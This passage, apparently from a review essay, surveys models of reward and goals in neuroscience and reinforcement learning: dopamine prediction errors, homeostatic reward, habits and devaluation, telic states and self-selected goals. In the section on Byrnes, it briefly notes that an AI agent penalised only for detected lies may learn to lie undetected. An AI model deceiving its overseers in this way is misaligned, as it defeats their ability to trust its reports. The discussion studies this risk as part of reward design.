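The procedure can compare only the goals on the list. Langosco and colleagues first saw an agent run to the right-hand end of every level, which fitted "move right" and "get to the wall" equally well. They could tell these goals apart only after they had thought of both and built a wall that the agent could run through.

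## Modelling goals on the brain's reward signals

Animals learn from rewards too, and researchers can record some of the signals involved. The best known come from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often in preference to food or sex. If a drug blocks their dopamine receptors, they learn more slowly to press a bar for food. Recordings from single neurons suggest that dopamine signals something other than reward, although these findings alone might suggest a simple reward signal.

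### The reward prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted such recordings using temporal difference learning, a method that Sutton and Barto had brought into psychology in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of each state. When it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it computes

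$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the future reward the learner expected, and $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the reward it received plus the discounted future reward it now expects. Subtracting the first from the second gives the reward prediction error, $\delta$. The learner then adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(s)$.

Suppose a light comes on and, one step later, a mouse gets cheese worth 1. The light is rare and unpredictable, so the value of the state before it stays close to 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and all values initially 0, the light produces an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$ and the cheese an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. If the mouse adds half of each error to its estimate, the value of the light rises to 0.5 after one trial and 0.75 after two, and approaches 1. The errors are then as follows:

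| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, if no cheese comes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light comes on | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheese is due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Schultz and colleagues describe the same three patterns in monkeys that had to touch a lever when a light came on to get a drop of juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate just when the juice was due, over a second after the light. In a related experiment, the burst returned when the juice came half a second early or late.

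The theory also explains an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food no longer produces an error. Byrnes's argument about a mouse that discovers its own reward signal late relies on the same effect.

According to this theory, dopamine signals $\delta$, not $r$. Fully expected cheese is still worth 1 but produces no dopamine burst. $\delta$ is the reward after potential-based shaping, with $V$ as the potential, so if $V$ stayed fixed, an animal that maximised its prediction errors would behave exactly like one that maximised reward. But each error changes $V$, and in Schultz and colleagues' account the animal uses the error to learn predictions and choose actions rather than trying to collect it.

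The recordings leave part of the model unsupported. The model predicts when the juice will come by giving the light a separate adjustable weight for every possible delay, but Schultz and colleagues say almost nothing was known about how the brain represents such delays. They also point out that a single error number doesn't identify the kind of reward. The neurons responded similarly to apple and juice, so an animal with no other information might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

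### Neurons with different expectations

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron compares the reward with the same average. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, propose that different neurons use different predictions, which together represent the whole range of likely rewards. This happens automatically if neurons differ in how strongly they weight good and bad surprises. Suppose cheese worth 1 appears half the time. A prediction $V$ stops changing when the upward and downward corrections balance:

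$$\alpha^{+} \times 0.5 \times (1 - V) = \alpha^{-} \times 0.5 \times V$$

With equal weights, $V$ settles at 0.5. It settles at 0.75 if $\alpha^{+}$ is three times $\alpha^{-}$, and at 0.25 if $\alpha^{-}$ is three times $\alpha^{+}$. A piece of cheese worth 0.6 is then worse than expected when $V$ is 0.75 and better than expected when $V$ is 0.25.

Dabney and colleagues tested this with recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Differences between mice don't explain this split, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above their normal rate and 5 below. In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% smell in a significantly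 optimistic way and 9 in a significantly pessimistic way, whereas chance would produce about 3 in total.

The best evidence for the mechanism is that the more strongly a neuron responded to good surprises relative to bad ones, the larger a reward had to be for the neuron to respond to it as a good surprise. Random noise in the recordings would not produce this correlation. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found the same relationship in single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) fitted a model to groups of dopamine neurons that send signals to different parts of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. In simulations, some groups estimated value more accurately than all the neurons together, while others consistently underestimated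 it.

A brain that represents the whole range of rewards could pursue goals that depend on more than the average, such as improving the worst tenth of outcomes. The mouse recordings don't show that the brain pursues such goals, because the mice received rewards without choosing between gambles.

### Working backwards from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reject the prediction error account. They propose that an animal looks back from a reward for its cause, checking whether a cue came before the reward more often than chance would explain. In their account, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn what causes it.

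The two directions can give different results. Suppose a light comes on ten times and cheese follows every time. If the mouse gets no other cheese, a light also precedes every piece. If the mouse gets ten more pieces at random times, cheese still follows every light, but a light precedes only half of the cheese.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice in which the two accounts make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where support for the prediction error theory was strongest. The results consistently favoured their own account. Five of the tests were:

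| Test | Prediction error account | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | The response starts high and falls slightly | The response rose with experience |
| The delay between cue and reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the cue falls | No significant change |
| The rewards stop | The response to the cue disappears as the mice stop licking in anticipation | The response outlasted the licking |
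| A second cue comes before the first cue's reward | Dopamine dips at the second cue | A weaker but positive response |
| Two cues precede a reward, and researchers suppress dopamine from the second cue until the reward | The mice don't learn | Every mouse learned |

The first result is particularly hard for the standard theory to explain, because a prediction error can't be larger than the error for a completely unexpected reward. A low initial value for the sugar is unlikely to explain the result, because the mice licked it up eagerly from the first delivery. In another test, Jeong and colleagues added rewards without a cue, as in the example of the random cheese. The response to the cue weakened faster than when the rewards stopped altogether, although the cue predicted its reward as reliably as before.

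These tests count against the usual versions of the theory. Every prediction error depends on how the animal divides its experience into states, and Jeong and colleagues concede that the theory might fit their data under some unknown set of states. But if the states can be chosen after seeing the recordings, the theory predicts very little, even though it can explain a great deal.

The dispute continues with *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), which reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. By this rule, a mouse learns as much from ten rewards spread over an hour as from sixty in the same hour. Standard models imply that it should learn more from sixty, because in these models it learns something from each pairing of cue and reward.

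Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a cue's association with reward more when they come unsignalled than when a different cue signals them. They take this as evidence that animals predict forwards, from cue to reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that mice may treat the two cues as alike, in which case a familiar cue still precedes every signalled reward.

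Neither account explains why cheese matters to the mouse. The prediction error formula takes $r$ as given, and Jeong and colleagues assume that some stimuli are innately meaningful.

### Reward as a return to balance

A video game produces a score that an engineer can feed to an agent as its reward, but no such number appears when a mouse eats cheese. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". The mouse tastes and smells the cheese through the same senses it uses for everything else, so its brain has to work out what the cheese is worth. Evolved circuits that turn certain tastes into reward could explain part of this, but the worth of food also depends on hunger and, in people, on moods and moral views. A hamburger may have little value to a vegetarian or to someone nervous about an exam.

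Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for the part that depends on bodily needs. The body keeps quantities such as water and temperature near a set point $h^*$. In the simplest version, the animal's "drive" is its distance from the set point, and the reward for something that changes the level $h$ by $k$ is the resulting fall in drive:

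$$D(h) = |h^* - h|, \qquad r = D(h) - D(h + k)$$

Suppose the set point for water is 10 and a drink adds 2.

| Water level | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The same drink can be good, worthless or bad depending on the agent's water level, but the reward is still Markov as long as the state includes that level. Ávila Pires and colleagues' apple-collecting agent used the same idea.

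The full model combines several needs:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$, which reproduces several familiar patterns of behaviour. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance. A drink is then worth $16 - 4 = 12$ at level 6 but only 4 at level 8, so a thirstier mouse values water more. The mouse is also risk-averse. At level 6, two certain units of water are worth 12, while an even chance of four units or none is worth $0.5 \times 16 = 8$. An unmet need also reduces the value of meeting another. If the mouse is also 4 below its set point for food, the drink at level 6 is worth only $\sqrt{256 + 256} - \sqrt{16 + 256} \approx 6.1$.

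### What the model proves about stability

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted distance from the set point. If $D_0$ is the starting drive and $D_1, D_2, \dots$ are the later ones, the total reward is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \dots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots)$$

The starting drive is fixed, so the only way to increase the reward is to reduce the sum of later drives.

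For example, a mouse at level 6 could reach the set point by taking two drinks, for a return of $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. Or it could first let its water fall to 4 and then take three drinks, for a return of $-2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.46 = 2.88$. Without discounting, both routes have a return of 4, so the mouse has no reason to avoid getting thirstier first. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy.

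That conclusion depends on their definition of reward. If the mouse instead received a penalty equal to its drive after each step, the total penalty would be 2 for the direct route and 12 for the detour, even without discounting. So discounting is necessary for stability if reward is the change in drive, but not in general.

The proof assumes a discount factor below 1 and covers only paths that end at the set point. The same algebra works for endless paths if the drive stays within some limit. The model also assumes that the set point is fixed, that the animal knows its internal state, and that it estimates the effects of food and drink correctly on average.

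The last assumption matters because a drink is rewarding before the body has absorbed it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a drink's effect on the body from its taste. They cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and through a stomach tube to another. Only the group given water by mouth switched to the yellow key. In this model, saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the brain overestimate its benefit, and a convincing plastic cheese would be rewarding for the same reason.

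Animals also respond to needs they anticipate. In another experiment, researchers gave rats a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner learned the same response, because warming up before the alcohol kept it closer to the set point afterwards. A simple thermostat couldn't do this, since it responds only once the temperature has changed.

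Physiological evidence also suggests that bodily needs affect the dopamine system. Ghrelin, a hunger hormone, increases the activity of dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin reduce it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the model to dopamine responses in animals that need salt. This evidence supports a link between need and reward, but many formulas besides Keramati and Gutkin's would give a hungry animal more reward for food. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards with no known set point, such as company or novelty.

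### Separate needs or a common currency

Many researchers who study the neuroscience of economic choice think the brain converts different goods into a "common currency", so that it can compare a meal with a theatre ticket. Recordings give this view some support, since some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, respond to the value of a drink on offer regardless of which drink it is. Juechems and Summerfield instead propose that the brain tracks each need separately and acts on whichever is greatest.

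They extend the idea of a set point to goals such as wealth, status and a career. On their account, a student first decides to become a lawyer and then values studying because it brings that goal closer, without having to compare the total reward of every possible future. They also cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful.

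Juechems and Summerfield's main evidence from brain imaging is an experiment in which people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their payment depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. This payment rule is the worst-case objective that Skalse and Abate showed a single Markov reward usually can't express. People gave about equal weight to the numbers on offer and to which animal they were short of. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance, and activity in another tracked the imbalance. Juechems and Summerfield admit that the experiment converted both animals into money. It also paid people to keep the numbers balanced, so it doesn't show that they treat ordinary goods this way.

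Their proposal also retains a kind of common currency, because the drive formula combines all the needs into one number and defines reward as the change in that number. The value of an outcome in this currency varies with the animal's needs, as when hunger cut the value of a drink from 12 to 6.1. Orbitofrontal neurons could therefore represent value on a single scale even if other circuits tracked each need separately. Combining the needs also makes every pair of outcomes comparable, so the formula can't represent the incomparable values that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan were concerned about.

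The account of careers is more speculative than the account of thirst. Biology can plausibly supply a set point for water, but not for becoming a lawyer. If reward is progress towards a goal, reward can't also explain why a person chose that goal. Juechems and Summerfield recognise this circularity. They suggest that people may adopt some goals as means to simpler ones and others from friends or advertising, but they admit that they don't know how people set their goals.

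### Innate circuits that respond to thoughts

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it. The cortex and some connected regions learn a model of the world and the value of possible plans. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward signals, such as pain for injury and pleasure for eating when hungry. The difficulty is that these circuits are fixed by birth, while most of what people care about involves concepts they learn later.

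In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a spider to illustrate a possible solution. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects the knowledge that a spider is somewhere behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider produced a negative reward, people would learn that closing their eyes solved the problem. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict when the innate detector will fire, and that these predictions feed back into the reward circuits. Thinking about the hidden spider then produces a real negative reward. Thoughts can produce positive rewards in the same way, such as when somebody realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

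Learned values can also conflict with innate rewards. For example, someone may refuse an addictive drug because of a learned value, even though taking it would be innately rewarding. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, and Byrnes describes this as editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

Nearly all the rewards that AI engineers use are what Byrnes calls "behaviourist", meaning that they depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. If engineers penalise only the lies that somebody detects, a capable agent may learn to lie undetected. Human social drives seem to work differently, because people can feel pride or shame about things that nobody else will know. Byrnes therefore recommends studying rewards that depend partly on what an agent is thinking. Bowling and colleagues' framework could include such a reward only if the designer's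 observations covered the agent's internal activity, since otherwise an honest agent and an undetected liar could produce the same history.

The designer must also decide how long to train the agent, a problem for which Byrnes has no general solution. With more training, the agent's learned values match its reward more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. If the designer stops early, the values may generalise to new situations in unintended ways.

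Much of this model is conjecture. Physiological evidence supports the claim that the hypothalamus influences dopamine neurons, and many recordings fit the idea that the brain learns values from reward. But Byrnes infers the role of thoughts in social reward mainly from everyday behaviour and evolutionary reasoning. The recommendation for AI also requires that designers can reliably identify the relevant thoughts. If the detector misclassifies some other thought as honesty, training will reinforce that thought, much as saccharin reinforces drinking something with no nutritional value.

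## Modelling goals as representations in the brain

Recordings of dopamine show how animals learn from reward, but not whether an animal expects the reward when it acts. A mouse that presses a lever for cheese may press because it expects cheese and wants some, or only because pressing has brought cheese before. Psychologists can distinguish these cases by making the cheese unappealing to the mouse and seeing if it still presses.

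### Making the reward worthless

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran this test on hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food that didn't depend on pressing. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and the other group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever without giving them any food. In two experiments, rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference can't be a general effect of acquiring an aversion.

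The last stage has to be run without food, because otherwise the rats could have learned to press less from the food's unpleasant taste. To press less without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

The formal model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the experiment by changing the food's reward from 1 to −1. Suppose a mouse eats one step after pressing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A mouse that relies on a stored value for pressing still values it at 0.9, because pressing has never led to anything bad. A mouse that predicts the food and looks up its current worth values pressing at $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$, so it stops pressing.

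Abel and Ho treat this kind of sensitivity as evidence of a goal, because goals combine with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run a marathon without injury, and learns that stretching prevents injuries, will start to stretch. But an agent that plans to get the most reward would also stop pressing once it knew that the food's reward was −1, so the test doesn't count against reward maximisation. It rules out only an agent whose actions depend entirely on stored values or habits.

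### When an action becomes a habit

Rats can fail the same test after more training. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats that had practised long after mastering the task kept pressing for the devalued food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) notes that such rats would reject the food if someone offered it. The usual explanation is that the surroundings now trigger the action directly, without thought of its outcome. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum can make rats sensitive to the outcome again.

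Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a link between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, so the amount of practice may not be what matters. If a mouse gets a pellet for every ten presses, raising its rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its pellets from two to four. If a pellet instead becomes available every 30 seconds on average, the mouse gets about two a minute at either rate. Rats do form habits more readily on the second kind of schedule.

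Bouton's own experiments suggest instead that habits depend on how predictable the reward is. Rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was on, and about half of the tones brought no food. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the food was devalued, although about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when there is no tone. When every tone brought food, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward is certain. Dickinson's explanation does not easily account for the difference, because in both groups pressing earned food during the tone and never outside it. But predictability isn't the whole explanation either, because when the signal was a lever sliding into the box instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether or not the food was certain.

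*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that in many studies actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. Bouton found that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can restore sensitivity to the outcome, so habits aren't permanent either. Whether a rat is pursuing food therefore depends on where and at what point in training we test it.

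### Learning what a goal is worth

A rat may represent a food without knowing that the food has lost its value. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, published in the early 1990s, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then became ill once. They pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sugar water again before it. Rescorla found that a single illness reduced pressing even without another taste. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) suspected that the difference depended on how close the action was to the reward. The rats in the earlier Balleine and Dickinson experiments had to push open a panel to reach the reward after pressing the lever, and Rescorla's didn't.

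To test this, they trained 16 rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order, which was reversed for half the rats. After one session with sugar water, half the rats were immediately given an injection that made them ill. The other half got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, without any sugar water, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again made them perform the first action less often but didn't affect the second.

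An action early in a sequence therefore seems to depend on a stored value, but the value is that of the sugar water, not the action. The rat works out what pressing leads to, then uses the value it last experienced for that outcome. Balleine and colleagues attribute the second action to a different process, in which cues close to the reward influence behaviour directly. A rat can therefore act on both an up-to-date value and an outdated one within a few seconds.

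### Goals that decide what counts as a reward

To override a habit, the brain has to keep the current goal active while the habit favours a different response. In a widely used theory from 2001, Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, maintains patterns of activity that represent goals and the means to achieve them. These patterns bias processing in other parts of the brain towards whatever suits the goal. For example, people who see the word "green" in red ink tend to read the word, but they can name the ink colour if that is their task. Suppose the habit of reading has a strength of 3 and naming the colour has a strength of 1. If the goal adds 3 to naming, naming wins by 4 to 3, but the habit remains after the goal is gone. The theory still includes reward, as the signal from which the prefrontal cortex learns which patterns to maintain.

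A goal can also turn an arbitrary outcome into a reward. Samuel McDougle and colleagues showed this in a 2022 brain-imaging study, in which people learned by trial and error to obtain unfamiliar abstract images. The images had value only because the experiment had made them the goal, yet they produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Activity in prefrontal areas suggested that these areas help to shape the signals. For reasons like this, Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued in 2023 that theories of learning should start from goals.

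*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) discusses a more everyday example from children's play. In a 2023 study by Chu and Schulz, some pencils on a wall were within reach and others required a jump. Most four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil took one within reach, but children invited to play a game preferred to jump. In another task, children told to get some stickers walked straight to them, while most of those invited to play followed a spiral on the floor. Gershman interprets this as children pursuing their goals efficiently in both cases, but choosing different goals when playing. This is plausible, but almost any behaviour is efficient for some goal, so we would need other evidence that the children's goal was to follow the spiral.

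These findings fit badly with a reward that depends only on what happens in the world. If an image is worth 1 when it is the goal and 0 when it isn't, the reward $R_g$ has to depend on the goal $g$ as well as the state. This still fits the standard framework if we include $g$ in the state, much as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a drink depended on the body's water level. But $R_g$ presupposes the goal, so it can't explain why the person has that goal, and a complete model needs another mechanism for selecting $g$.

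### Telic states

The definition of $R_g$ also assumes that the agent already divides the world into states. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose that the goal creates this division. When we are hungry, they point out, we sort the objects around us by whether we can eat them, and when we are cold, we sort the same objects by whether they can produce heat. A mouse might sort four chambers like this:

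| Chamber | For a hungry mouse | For a cold mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese, warm | Good | Good |
| Cheese, cold | Good | Bad |
| No cheese, warm | Bad | Good |
| No cheese, cold | Bad | Bad |

The hungry mouse can ignore the temperature and the cold mouse can ignore the cheese, so each needs only two categories, but the two mice need different ones.

For the formal definition, Amir and colleagues adopt Bowling and colleagues' view of a goal as a preference over probability distributions of histories. Let $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ be the set of all these distributions, and let $A \sim_g B$ mean that $A$ and $B$ are equally good for goal $g$. A telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a group of distributions that are all equally good, and the goal's state representation is the set of all such groups:

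$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g$$

If the hungry mouse cares only about its chance of getting cheese, all the ways of having a 90% chance belong to the same telic state, whichever route the mouse takes.

The groups are well defined only if "equally good" is transitive, and people's choices sometimes aren't. In a workshop version of the paper, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) reply that people judge options from random samples of experience, so their choices can be inconsistent even if the underlying preference isn't. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) introduces a more serious problem. To allow for a limited ability to tell distributions apart, it treats two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a 50% chance is equivalent to 58%, and 58% to 66%, but 50% isn't equivalent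 to 66%, so we can't sort the distributions into separate groups. Fixed cut-offs avoid this, and the paper's worked example uses them.

### Learning and measuring with telic states

An agent learns in this framework by making its behaviour more like the behaviour it wants. The telic distance from a policy $\pi$ to a telic state $S$ is

$$\min_{P \in S} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\pi)$$

where $P_\pi$ is the distribution of histories that the policy produces, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose a mouse finds cheese in 20% of its runs, and $S$ contains the distributions with a 50% chance. The distance is

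$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.22$$

This number measures how unlikely the mouse is to succeed half the time by luck. Once there are many runs, each extra run multiplies the probability of that happening by about $e^{-0.22} = 0.8$. The learning rule adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the distance.

Amir and colleagues apply the rule to a choice between two levers and say that it leads to "probability matching", a pattern often seen in people. The term usually means choosing each option in proportion to how often it wins. If the left lever wins 70% of the time and the right one 30%, matching means choosing left 70% of the time. Under their rule, how often left is chosen depends on the target, so it agrees with matching only by coincidence. For a target of winning half the time, the rule leads to choosing left half the time, because $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5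 \times 0.3 = 0.5$.

Amir and colleagues also tried to infer goals from the behaviour of real rats. A smell signalled whether sugar water was available on the left, on the right or on both sides, and one side gave a larger or quicker drink than the other. They scored each rat's history by a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small drinks, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices. They chose the weights that gave the rat the highest score, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real rats had larger weights for large drinks and short delays, but not for the right-hand side. In one rat, reaction times were also related to the score.

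These weights are weaker evidence about goals than they seem, because the best weights are always proportional to the rat's average differences and so only restate what the rat tended to get. For example, a rat with average differences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0 gets weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and a score of 0.5. If a rat went right every time from habit, going right would get a large weight, as if it were the rat's goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the agent's own actions from its possible goals. A devaluation test would show whether the rats were pursuing the larger drinks.

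### Do telic states replace reward?

The 2024 paper proposes replacing rewards with goals, while the 2025 paper by Amir and colleagues presents telic states as an extension of reward-based learning, with reward maximisation as one goal among many. The second description is more accurate. If a preference satisfies Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, a Markov reward can express it, and each telic state is the set of distributions with the same expected utility. The framework covers more than reward only when a preference violates an axiom. One of the 2024 paper's examples of a goal beyond ordinary reward is a preference for certain observations after certain actions, scored by a weighted sum of transitions. An ordinary reward can express this preference if the state includes the last action.

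Telic states also leave out information that an agent needs. If a goal ranks histories by whether the mouse has eaten, a mouse in the corridor and a mouse at the start are in the same telic state, because neither has eaten. One has to go forward and the other has to turn right, so a policy that depends only on the telic state can't guide both. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping discards information and needn't have the Markov property. The agent would need a second description of where it is, and the goal could then determine which parts of that description to ignore.

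The 2025 paper predicts that agents with telic states would learn certain long tasks faster, such as visiting several places in order, each within a set time of the last. According to the paper, a Markov representation of such a task would generally need exponentially many states. But if missing a deadline makes the agent start over, a reward machine needs to store only the latest place reached and the time since then. For five places and limits of ten steps, that takes about 40 machine states. A fair test would compare agents with telic states to agents with this memory, and nobody has yet shown that telic states would do better.

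### An agent that selects its own goals

Gershman proposes a two-level account of where $g$ comes from. At the lower level, the agent has a goal $g$ and learns to maximise the reward $R_g$ in an ordinary Markov decision process. At the upper level, which Gershman calls a meta-MDP, choosing a goal is an action. The state of the meta-MDP is a pair $(g, \omega)$, where $\omega$ describes the agent, including what it has learned. A "subjective function" is the value function of the meta-MDP. It is subjective because two agents in the same maze can value the same goal differently.

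The upper level can't simply choose the goal with the highest value, because the agent would then keep choosing the nearest goal it knew how to reach. Gershman instead suggests expected prediction error, which replaces the rewards in the usual sum with reward prediction errors $\delta_t$:

$$U_g^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\Big] = V_g^\pi(s) - \hat V_g^\pi(s)$$

Here $V$ is the policy's true value for the goal and $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate, which stays fixed during the calculation. For any one goal, maximising $U$ is the same as maximising value, because prediction errors are a form of shaped reward. But different goals have different estimates, so maximising $U$ instead of value can change which goal the agent chooses.

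Suppose a mouse can choose between three goals:

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese by a familiar route | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The end of a new tunnel | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The top of a wall it can't climb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse chooses the tunnel. Once it knows the tunnel well, its estimate rises to 0.8, the error falls to 0, and it moves on. Neither a goal it has mastered nor an impossible one attracts it. Gershman also allows a mixture of value and error, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

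$$\alpha V + (1-\alpha)U = V - (1-\alpha)\hat V$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the cheese scores 0.18, the tunnel 0.56 and the wall 0. After the mouse has mastered the tunnel, the tunnel's score falls to 0.16 and the mouse returns to the cheese.

This model keeps reward maximisation at both levels. The goal sets the reward at the lower level, and the upper level maximises a sum of prediction errors. Gershman notes that the whole system could be written as one ordinary MDP with a larger state. The two-level version is easier to compute because the agent can ignore other goals while it pursues one. The agent may also persist too long with a bad goal, as people do.

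### Can an agent predict its own surprises?

To calculate expected prediction error, the mouse would have to know the true value of reaching the end of the tunnel, but it has only an estimate. If it could tell that 0.3 was too low, it could raise the estimate, and the expected error would disappear. Gershman recognises that the upper level must anticipate which goals will bring positive errors. The agent could do this with a separate predictor that learns, for instance, that its estimates for unfamiliar tunnels are usually too low. That predictor would be an important part of the agent, but the formula doesn't specify how it should work.

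Gershman argues that the measure is also hard to cheat. If the agent made every state rewarding, its estimates would rise too and the errors would disappear. If it created errors by learning slowly, it would obtain less value. The second argument holds only if slow learning makes the agent's behaviour worse. A mouse that knew the way to the cheese but kept its estimate at 0 would have an expected error of 0.9 every time.

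The psychological evidence is suggestive. In a gambling experiment, people's momentary happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the total is lower. Pigeons in a 1974 experiment chose a 50% chance of food over certain food, but only when coloured lights announced whether the food was coming. Gershman suggests the pigeons underestimated the food's value, so good news produced positive prediction errors on average. By contrast, people at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests. Gershman suggests they are too optimistic and so expect a negative error.

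The theory can therefore explain both seeking and avoiding information, depending on what we assume about the estimate $\hat V$, so a firm prediction requires an independent measure of $\hat V$. Gershman offers some evidence of this kind. Pigeons mainly make the odd choice when the food comes long after the light, and a long delay should make underestimation more likely.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon raise a more general objection to two-level models. If a higher-level preference determines the goal, something else must determine that preference, and so on without end. They suggest choosing goals whose telic states the agent can all reach with only small changes to its policy. In a simulation of an agent walking along a line, their algorithm added an intermediate target when the original was out of reach. Similarly, a chess player begins by developing pieces instead of planning checkmate. But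 a goal that treats all experiences as equally good has only one telic state, which the agent has always reached. This empty goal meets the reachability criterion, so the agent needs another reason to want finer distinctions, and the source of that reason must also be explained.

### Pursuing goals and combining them

Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, in a 2014 model of the brain's goal system, separate choosing a goal from pursuing it. While choosing, the brain weighs a goal's benefits against its drawbacks. After committing, it evaluates events mainly by whether they bring the goal closer. A mouse deciding whether to cross a room for cheese might therefore care a lot about a crumb near its nest, but ignore the same crumb once it is on its way. This model also keeps reward, but the brain calculates value differently after it adopts a goal. This could explain why people persist with goals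 they would no longer choose.

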